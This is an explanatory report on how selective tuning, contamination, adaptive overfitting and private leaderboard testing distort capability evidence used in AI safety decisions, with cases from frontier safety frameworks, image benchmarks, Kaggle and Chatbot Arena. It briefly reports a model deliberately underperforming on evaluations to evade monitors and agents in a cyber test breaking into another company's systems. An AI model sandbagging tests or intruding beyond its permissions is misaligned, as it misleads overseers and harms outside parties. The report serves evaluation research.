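# How selective tuning and cherry-picked demos distort the capability evidence behind AI safety decisions

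## How capability evidence reaches a safety decision

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies that build the most advanced models run many of them. Some measure skill in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and companies often publish the scores in their launch announcements. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. This second kind helps a company decide whether to release a model, who may use it, and what protections to add.

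Many large developers have published a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, on how danger tests lead to decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks center on the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator sets in advance and that calls for stronger safeguards or a different release decision. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply one to the EU AI Office.

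### Two thresholds in force in late 2026

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

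A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks (exploits), at every level of severity, with no human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new plan of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

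Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its first threshold concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic commits to giving such models at least its ASL-3 protections: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, a continual search for ways around the classifiers, and tighter security. The first version of the policy went further by committing Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current version separates what the company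 plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Neither threshold contains a number to compare test scores with. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, notes that OpenAI's document does not discuss the details of its tests either. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, eight scored 10% or less for quantifying thresholds. Someone therefore has to argue, after the scores are in, whether they show that a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves considerable room for interpretation.

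### From test to decision: the case of Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how capability evidence reaches a safety decision. Under the company's framework, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, a Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

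OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests. The company could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A *rule-out* demonstrates that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI had made one for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, below Critical. A *rule-in* demonstrates that a model has reached the threshold, for example through a test in which it breaks into one hardened system after another without help. In early August OpenAI had neither for Astra, and it treated the missing rule-out as enough reason to act. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

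OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. OpenAI was responding partly to the Astra finding and partly to an incident in which agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

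The rule-in came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of public tasks in which a model must write exploits for known flaws. Because a perfect score could also mean that the answers were in the training data, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with much less output, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

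OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model, which *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's first at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

The model could not have memorized the two zero-days, so the case for real ability is strong. The case that it meets the exact wording of the threshold is weaker. The threshold requires *many* critical systems, but the published results cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts failed in the expert-led work. A cautious developer can accept that gap, because the risk is adding an unnecessary safeguard. The same gap would be much more worrying if the developer were ruling the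 capability out.

### Where selection enters

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break an evaluation into parts, including the task, the exact version of the system, its tools and computing budget, the prompts, the metric and the statistical analysis. Somebody chooses each of these and can do so to favor a particular result.

Old public test tasks risk *contamination*, which means that a model's training data includes the test's questions, answers or hidden grading rules. A model that has read the solution to a coding puzzle online may reproduce it and still fail a new puzzle of the same difficulty. A *held-out test* avoids this by keeping the items from everyone who builds or tunes the system, as when an outside institute writes new questions and never shows them to the developer. OpenAI's 20 recent flaws were fresh but not clearly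 held-out, since the same company built the model and the test. Even when the items are secret, a developer can use *benchmark-targeted tuning*, often called benchmaxxing, to train or adjust a model towards a test's style and subject, for instance by training it on thousands of home-made puzzles in the format of a well-known exam.

Developers also keep many versions of a model, and the one tested may not be the one customers get. If a team tries forty versions on the same questions and releases the one that scores highest, some of its lead will be luck, and it will probably do worse on new questions. When people choose later versions of a system by how earlier ones did on the same test, the resulting rise in scores is called *adaptive overfitting*.

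Test results also depend on the set-up. A model in a danger test usually works inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. The model's permissions also affect the results. OpenAI states that its published Astra results reflect the access it grants through Daybreak Blue, a route meant for defensive security work, and not the default product. A test of the default product would have measured the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal would be little evidence of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

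The number of attempts can greatly change a reported success rate. If a model succeeds at an attack once in twenty tries on average, a single run has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, over ten independent runs, and about 92% over fifty. All three figures describe the same model honestly, provided the developer says how many attempts each one covers. A *demo* is a chosen example of a system succeeding, shown without a full count of the attempts. An example is a video of a model taking over a server that the developer picked from an unknown number of recordings.

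Analysts also choose the metric, the pass mark and which runs to exclude, and they have more choices to make when people take part. An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a risky or related task with and without AI help. For example, researchers might give half of a group of students a chatbot and score everyone on the same laboratory procedure. Carro and colleagues class such human studies separately from capability evaluations, though both can inform the same safety decision. *Preregistration*, which means recording the test, the analysis and the pass mark before anyone knows the results, limits the analyst's choices. In the student trial, the team could file a dated plan that names its main outcome before the first student arrives.

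The last step is publication, where *selective reporting* can occur, meaning that some results are published and others are not because of what they show. For example, a developer might publish only the four benchmarks out of nine on which its new model beats its rivals. Carro and colleagues warn that governments without well-designed evaluations risk relying on such information. Outside testing only partly solves this while developers control what testers may publish. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contains a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

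### Why the direction of the error matters

Evidence can make a model look more capable than it is (*inflation*) or less capable (*masking*). Inflation occurs, for example, when testers credit a model with inventing an exploit that it reproduced from memory. A time limit can cause masking by cutting off a long attack that the model would have finished.

Inflation can lead a developer to impose unnecessary restrictions. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work, and if the model were weaker than its tests suggested, that disruption would serve no purpose. Inflation can also do slower harm, because a warning that turns out to rest on a contaminated test makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Masking can lead a developer to release a dangerous model for general use without the protections its real ability requires. That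 is usually the graver mistake, and it is also harder to notice because people seldom recheck a reassuring result.

A developer gains from a high score on a commercial benchmark, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities can lead to paused training, expensive monitoring and a late launch, so a low score is often more convenient. A low score can go unchallenged without any bad faith, because a team near its deadline has little reason to spend another week trying to overturn a reassuring result. But a reputation for alarming power may also help sell a model, so the type of test alone is not enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

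Models can help hide their own capabilities. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model is able to do this but not that it tends to.

### Elicitation as a form of tuning

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers is one of the simplest methods.

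Ruling out a dangerous capability depends on serious elicitation in a way that ruling one in does not. One genuine success at a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, however many failures came before it, although a threshold that demands reliability needs more evidence. A failure may be due to the model or to a poor test set-up, and testers can tell which only by trying hard to draw out the ability. Even if a model fails all of twenty independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to the set-up the testers used.

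Anthropic's published history of its policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought there was a low risk that weak elicitation had made its tests substantially understate the models' capabilities. It had also finished one round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. By February 2026, it was writing that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

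Hard elicitation also tends to inflate scores, though, because picking the best prompt is a kind of tuning to the test. Suppose testers try ten prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and if the ten results are independent, the best of them will average nearly 58%. On 100 fresh tasks, the winning prompt would fall back to about 50%, whereas a prompt that really helped would keep its gain.

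This bias does little harm when testers are trying to rule out a dangerous capability. If the danger threshold is 80% and the best of ten determined efforts reaches 58%, the true figure is probably lower still, and the testers can be more confident that the model falls short with the methods they tried. But in an estimate of how capable the model is, or a comparison with a rival, the extra eight points are an error. Testers who want an unbiased number should tune on one set of tasks and report the score on another. They should not tune less, because that would replace an inflated score with one that hides some of what the model can do.

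Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on how well they justify that their elicitation is thorough enough. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because both acknowledge that testers must match what realistic attackers could do, but neither gives quantitative specifics. Five of the twelve companies scored zero. Companies scored lower on explaining how later improvements, such as fine-tuning or a better scaffold, affect an assessment, with seven scoring 10% or less. This is a serious omission because a new scaffold can push a model over a capability threshold months after its developer concluded that the model was below it. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or shape its test methods.

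The grades apply to what the companies wrote. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's 90% is also a grade for a written description, and a company can describe thorough elicitation well but run out of time to do it.

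## Reused test sets in image recognition and Kaggle contests

Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. Research communities have scored one model after another on the same test set for years, and each score has influenced the next design. This reuse creates a risk of adaptive overfitting. Theorists worked out how severe this overfitting could be several years before large studies measured how often it happens in image recognition and on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model.

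### How scores leak the answers

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Its score on a test of n items will differ a little from its true accuracy through luck. If someone fixes k classifiers before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) begins its analysis from this standard bound, which implies that the worst error grows like √(log k / n). Because of the logarithm, adding classifiers increases the error very slowly. With 10,000 items and 1,000 classifiers, all the scores will lie within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, and with a million classifiers the margin widens only to 3.0 points.

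The bound no longer holds if people use earlier scores to choose classifiers. The error can then grow like √(k/n), which is far worse.

If 1,000 guessers toss a coin for every answer on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, their scores will cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the best guesser will get about 51.6%. Suppose an analyst then sees the 1,000 scores, but none of the correct answers, and reverses every answer from the guessers who scored below 50%. This raises the average score to 50.4%. The analyst then answers each question by majority vote. The right answer leads by about 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new questions the vote would score 50%, because the guessers have no skill. With 4,000 guessers, the best individual would reach only 51.8% on the original test, but the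 vote would reach about 69%.

Blum and Hardt tried a version of this attack on a simulated Kaggle contest that used 4,000 labels to calculate leaderboard scores. Their leaderboard score kept improving as they made more submissions, while their accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed at chance.

Something similar can happen to an honest analyst. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of two 2015 papers. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (kept aside for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier, a common way to build a model. The classifier's reported accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%.

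### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had competed for almost a decade on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, whose main contest used 1,000 categories. They had often tuned their models directly on the test images, which made both datasets obvious places to look for this kind of damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions for the people who checked the labels.

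Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
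| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drop could come from overfitting to the old images, a difference in kind between the old and new images, or sampling error. Sampling error is only about one point for 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drop. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones. The stronger models mostly came later and had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if overfitting were the cause, their lead should have mostly disappeared on the new one. Instead, their lead grew, with each additional point on the old test corresponding to about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

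Recht and colleagues' preferred explanation for the lower scores is that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, paid workers look at a grid of candidate photographs and select those that show a given object. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test from the same pool of candidates. On the version with the photographs that workers had selected most often, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. With a looser cut-off they scored 3.2 points lower, and on the main version, which aimed to match the original selection rates, they scored 11.8 points lower. A seemingly minor choice about data cleaning can therefore change accuracy by 14 points. Image difficulty is an incomplete explanation, though, because workers selected the main version's photographs 73% of the time and the original ones 71% of the time, so by this measure the new images should have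 been no harder. The experiment also cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that would lower every model's score on the new test by about the same number of points.

The old test still almost always identified the better of two image classifiers. But capability thresholds depend on the level of ability, not the ranking. A rule requiring safeguards at 80% accuracy would have applied to the best ImageNet model on the old images but not on the new ones, even though both sets followed the same procedure.

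### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison. The organizers split the hidden labels into a public part, which produces the scores that teams see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The split is normally random, so the two parts should be equally hard, and a team that overfits to the public part should score worse on the private one.

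In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, most average gaps between public and private scores were within two percentage points, and the public score was about as likely to be the lower one as the higher. The gaps were typically below one point even among the top 10% of submissions, which had presumably adapted most to the public score. In one contest with over 24,000 submissions, the top entries' public scores were about one point higher than their private scores, but in another of similar size the private scores were higher.

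Five contests had much larger gaps. The one with the largest gap did not have a properly random split. The other four had very little data: one had 90 public test items, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and two had private sets of 100 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items as protection. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, presents large public-private gaps as a clear illustration of overfitting. However, some of its examples are the contests with the largest gaps on record, so they are a poor guide to the typical gap.

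The study's results most likely reflect a small amount of real overfitting. A finer statistical test found more large gaps than chance should produce, particularly among the top submissions. The test is imperfect because it assumes that submissions are independent, and many teams use the same software.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes how Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to climb the public leaderboard in a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data. The team led that leaderboard but finished eighth. Because there were close to 2,000 participants, most of the team's skill must have been genuine, even though its public lead was not.

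Kaggle's rules probably account for some of the good results. The site limits how often teams can submit, and the private score decides who wins, so teams have reason to distrust a public score that looks too good.

### Why the worst case has been rare

The coin-tossing example assumes that guessers make independent mistakes, but real models' mistakes are much more alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Independent mistakes would have given 62%. If 1,000 models are near-copies, there are far fewer than 1,000 separate chances for one to win by luck. For models fixed in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk of a one-point error passes 5%. Accounting for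 similarity raises that number roughly fourfold. The proof for models that people choose adaptively needs stronger assumptions about how similar all the possible choices are.

Overfitting to a reused test set is also harder when there are more categories. A random guess between two categories is right half the time, and the score gives some information about every item. With 1,000 categories, nearly every random guess is wrong, so the score gives an analyst much less information to exploit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They also deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet. Their best method used a good existing model to narrow each image to a few likely labels, and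 it gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. An honest researcher is unlikely to use such an elaborate method by accident.

Researchers may also ignore most of the scores they see. If they act only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, a thousand disappointing results have little influence on the next design. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that do machine learning research. If an expert who hasn't seen the test results could rebuild a model from a short description, those results cannot have shaped the model much. These explanations are compatible, and Recht and colleagues found little reason to prefer one to another.

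### Automated tuning

Software that tunes models is less likely than a researcher to ignore small differences between scores. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) studied programs that choose both a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. They ran each method 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 attempts per run. For the larger datasets, they used scores on 500 items to guide the search and a separate set to measure true performance.

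Picking the best of 250 attempts inflates its score even under random search. To isolate the inflation caused by adaptive search, Schröder and colleagues examined every setting that Bayesian optimization proposed, not just the winner, and tested whether later proposals were more overfitted than earlier ones. The increase was statistically significant in 25 of 29 datasets with two categories and 16 of 19 with more than two, but in only 3 of 16 where the task was to predict a number.

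The final chosen models' scores were too high by an average of 3.3 points with two categories and 2.9 points with more. Those figures combine both kinds of overfitting. On the dataset the study examines most closely, the chosen model's score was 2.2 points too high, while the last proposals were overfitted by about 0.8 points on average. Larger sets of items reduced overfitting more for random search than for Bayesian optimization. With 100 items the two methods overfitted about equally, but with 5,000 items the error under Bayesian optimization was 3.3 times as large as under random search. Bayesian optimization still found better models.

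This is evidence against the Kaggle result, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the Kaggle contests had far more test items and people chose what to submit. An upward error of about three points would matter to a safety decision only if the score were that close to the pass mark. It is less clear whether a ranking holds when every developer tunes on the test set, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated that case.

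### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Preregistration prevents adaptive overfitting by forbidding adaptation. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) argues that this is generally too restrictive for modern data analysis. The alternative is to let analysts adapt freely but give them access to the test set only through an algorithm that limits how much they learn from it.

Dwork and colleagues designed one called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set but none to the holdout set. For each model that the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

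1. It computes the model's accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, for instance 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
2. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
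4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single holdout item has much effect on any answer. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. They proved that an algorithm with this property also prevents overfitting, because an analyst who can learn very little about individual items cannot tailor a model to them. The number of questions an analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of answers drawn from the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

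The method loses some precision, because with a threshold of 4 points, an answer can be wrong by about 4 points without anyone noticing. The experiment also used weaker settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. Someone has to keep the holdout set secret, run every submission on it, and turn analysts away once they have used up the budget.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for contests, is simpler. It stores the best score so far and publishes a new one only if a submission beats that score by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score is 80%. Submissions that score 80.6% and 55% both get back "80%". A submission that scores 81.3% gets back "81%", rounded to the nearest point, and this becomes the new best score.

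It works because the published score can change only about 100 times if each change is at least one point. However many submissions a team makes, all the feedback it receives can be summarized in a short list of when the score changed and to what. There are relatively few possible lists, so the calculation for classifiers fixed in advance still applies, with the bound now depending on the number of lists. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst error grows roughly like the cube root of (log k)/n.

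For tests of ordinary size, this guarantee is loose. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and the most favorable margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem still allows an error of about 16 points, more than the coin-tossers achieved. The guarantee is more useful under heavy use. After a million submissions, the limit is about 19 points, whereas the majority vote on an ordinary leaderboard would score practically 100%. In simulated attacks, the Ladder's error was well below the guaranteed limit and close to what the luckiest single guess would produce.

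Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few neighboring places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test measured the Ladder's drawbacks and not how much it helps. The main drawback is that teams that make small but real improvements get the same feedback as teams that made things worse. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a flaw in the method that causes severe overfitting of the leaderboard with small samples.

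### What changes for models trained on the web

The formulas above count only the information that leaks through scores. That was reasonable for Kaggle, where the test labels stay secret, and for image research, where researchers normally used the test labels only for scoring. Language models trained on web text also risk contamination, which happens when test answers appear in the training data. One leaked answer sheet does more damage than thousands of scores, and limiting submissions doesn't help once the model has trained on it.

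Test answers in the training data could change how models rank as well as inflate their scores. The ImageNet models kept their order because they had learned from the same training images and their scores fell by similar amounts on the new test. Developers of language models use different and largely undisclosed data. If one company's data includes the answers to a test and a rival's does not, the first company's model can score higher without being better.

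Developers also get much more feedback than a Kaggle team. A company with its own copy of a benchmark can run it as often as it likes, read every wrong answer, and collect training data for the questions its model failed. Many language-model benchmarks also report several scores, such as one per subject. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when people can weight these scores however they like, the number of test items needed for reliable reuse can grow exponentially with the number of scores. This weakens the argument that acting only on clear improvements keeps a benchmark reliable, since a model can improve on many combinations of scores.

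Questions with open-ended numerical answers get a lot of the protection that comes from having many categories, but a multiple-choice exam with four options gets little.

AI systems increasingly search for higher benchmark scores themselves. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes loops in which a language model writes and revises programs to raise a benchmark score, and the programs become fitted to the benchmark's particular cases without anyone intending it. For agents that improve themselves, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter method related to the Ladder. The agent learns only whether the evaluator accepted a change, and the evaluator sets its standard of proof to allow for every possible sequence of acceptances and rejections.

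Tests for dangerous capabilities are often very small by the standards of this research. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items, while OpenAI's test of Astra on recent browser flaws had 20. If the true success rate is 50%, picking the best of ten equally good prompts inflates the score by an average of nearly eight percentage points on 100 tasks and about 17 on 20 tasks. On Kaggle, the private leaderboard would expose this inflation at the end of the contest, but a developer has no such check unless someone has kept a second set of tasks in reserve.

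## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, relies on new questions from those visitors every day rather than on a hidden test set like Kaggle's. But a company can test many versions of a model there in private and put only one on the public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) traced 27 private versions to Meta in the months before the company released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and argued that such testing can raise a score by tens of points. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. The estimates differ mostly because the two sides count different things as inflation.

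### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Raw win rates would be misleading because a model that mostly faces weak opponents wins more often than an equally good one that faces strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is 1/(1 + e<sup>b−a</sup>).

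Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each one into an Arena score of 1000 + (400/ln 10) × strength. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle, 100 points means winning 64% of battles, and 10 points means winning 51.4%. The method can also compare models that have never been paired. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads C by 200 points and should beat C 76% of the time.

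Every score contains some luck. The standard error of a model's score is about 347/√n points after n votes against opponents of equal strength, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The luckiest of several equal models

If a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be too high by chance. The same happens when testers keep the best of ten equally good prompts. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true score, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 above it.

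| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few variants account for most of the inflation in the best score. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only a quarter of a standard error, whereas cutting the votes from 3,000 to 1,000 raises every figure by about 70%.

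### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. The published data leave out private tests, so they also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 private models identified themselves as Meta's, ten as Google's and seven as Amazon's. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The method is fallible, since some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and 14 models gave no usable answer.

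Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. The researchers had no access to the private scores and could not tell how much Meta gained or how many of the 27 models were candidates for the same release.

To measure the effect directly, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

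LMArena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the margins of error were around 20 points and two identical models will often score 17 points apart. But ordinary noise is enough to bias published scores when a company can choose which score to publish, and a company choosing between these two would have published 1069. The experiment therefore confirms how the bias arises, but a single pair is too little data to measure its average size. The 38-point difference between the two larger models probably includes a real difference in quality, though their intervals also overlap slightly.

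The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Withdrawing models can make the ratings unreliable, because Bradley-Terry scores assume that the conditions of comparison stay the same, while the mix of questions on the site kept changing. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through such a change altered the final ranking.

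### A lucky score or a better model

The two sides' estimates of the boost from private testing differ by a factor of about five. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text of their May 2025 version, but a summary box in the same version gives 100 points from ten. An earlier version had shown 100 points from 20. The operators replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the earlier simulation's result depended entirely on how widely the researchers had let the variants' scores spread.

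The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone inflates the best score. Both use a formula in which the bias grows with √(log N / n), where N is the number of variants and n the number of votes. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates the bias at this size. The direct calculation in the table gives 14. LMArena's simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11.

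The larger estimates appear only when the variants differ in true quality. Singh and colleagues consider this the realistic case because developers usually finish with several candidates trained in slightly different ways. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 56 points from choosing the best of 50. A direct calculation gives about 47 points, of which 43 are a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the chosen model. Only 4 points are luck, less than when the variants were identical, because the choice now depends mostly on real differences.

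The operators' argument is therefore strong. They write that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and the 43 points would remain after any number of new votes. Singh and colleagues are right that this part of the gain never disappears, but calling it bias in the released model's score is misleading. It is a bias if people read the score as typical of the company's models. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a better rival by testing many variants while the rival submitted one.

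There is a separate dispute over whether both companies had the same chance to test variants privately. LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena's policy on anonymous previews was already public, and Willison (2024), a blogger who writes about language models, quoted it a year before the dispute. The passage he quoted does not mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that this is allowed.

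The part of a score due to luck shrinks as more votes arrive after release. If the site pools old and new votes, a 13-point excess from 3,000 private votes falls to about 6 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. LMArena is right that the excess tends to zero, but it is largest on launch day, when a company is most likely to advertise its rank.

### Practicing on Arena's questions

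A real gain on Arena may not extend to other uses, particularly if the developer trained its model on Arena prompts. Developers that run a model on their own servers see every prompt Arena sends to it, so testing more variants gives them more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% between them. Old prompts are useful for training because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

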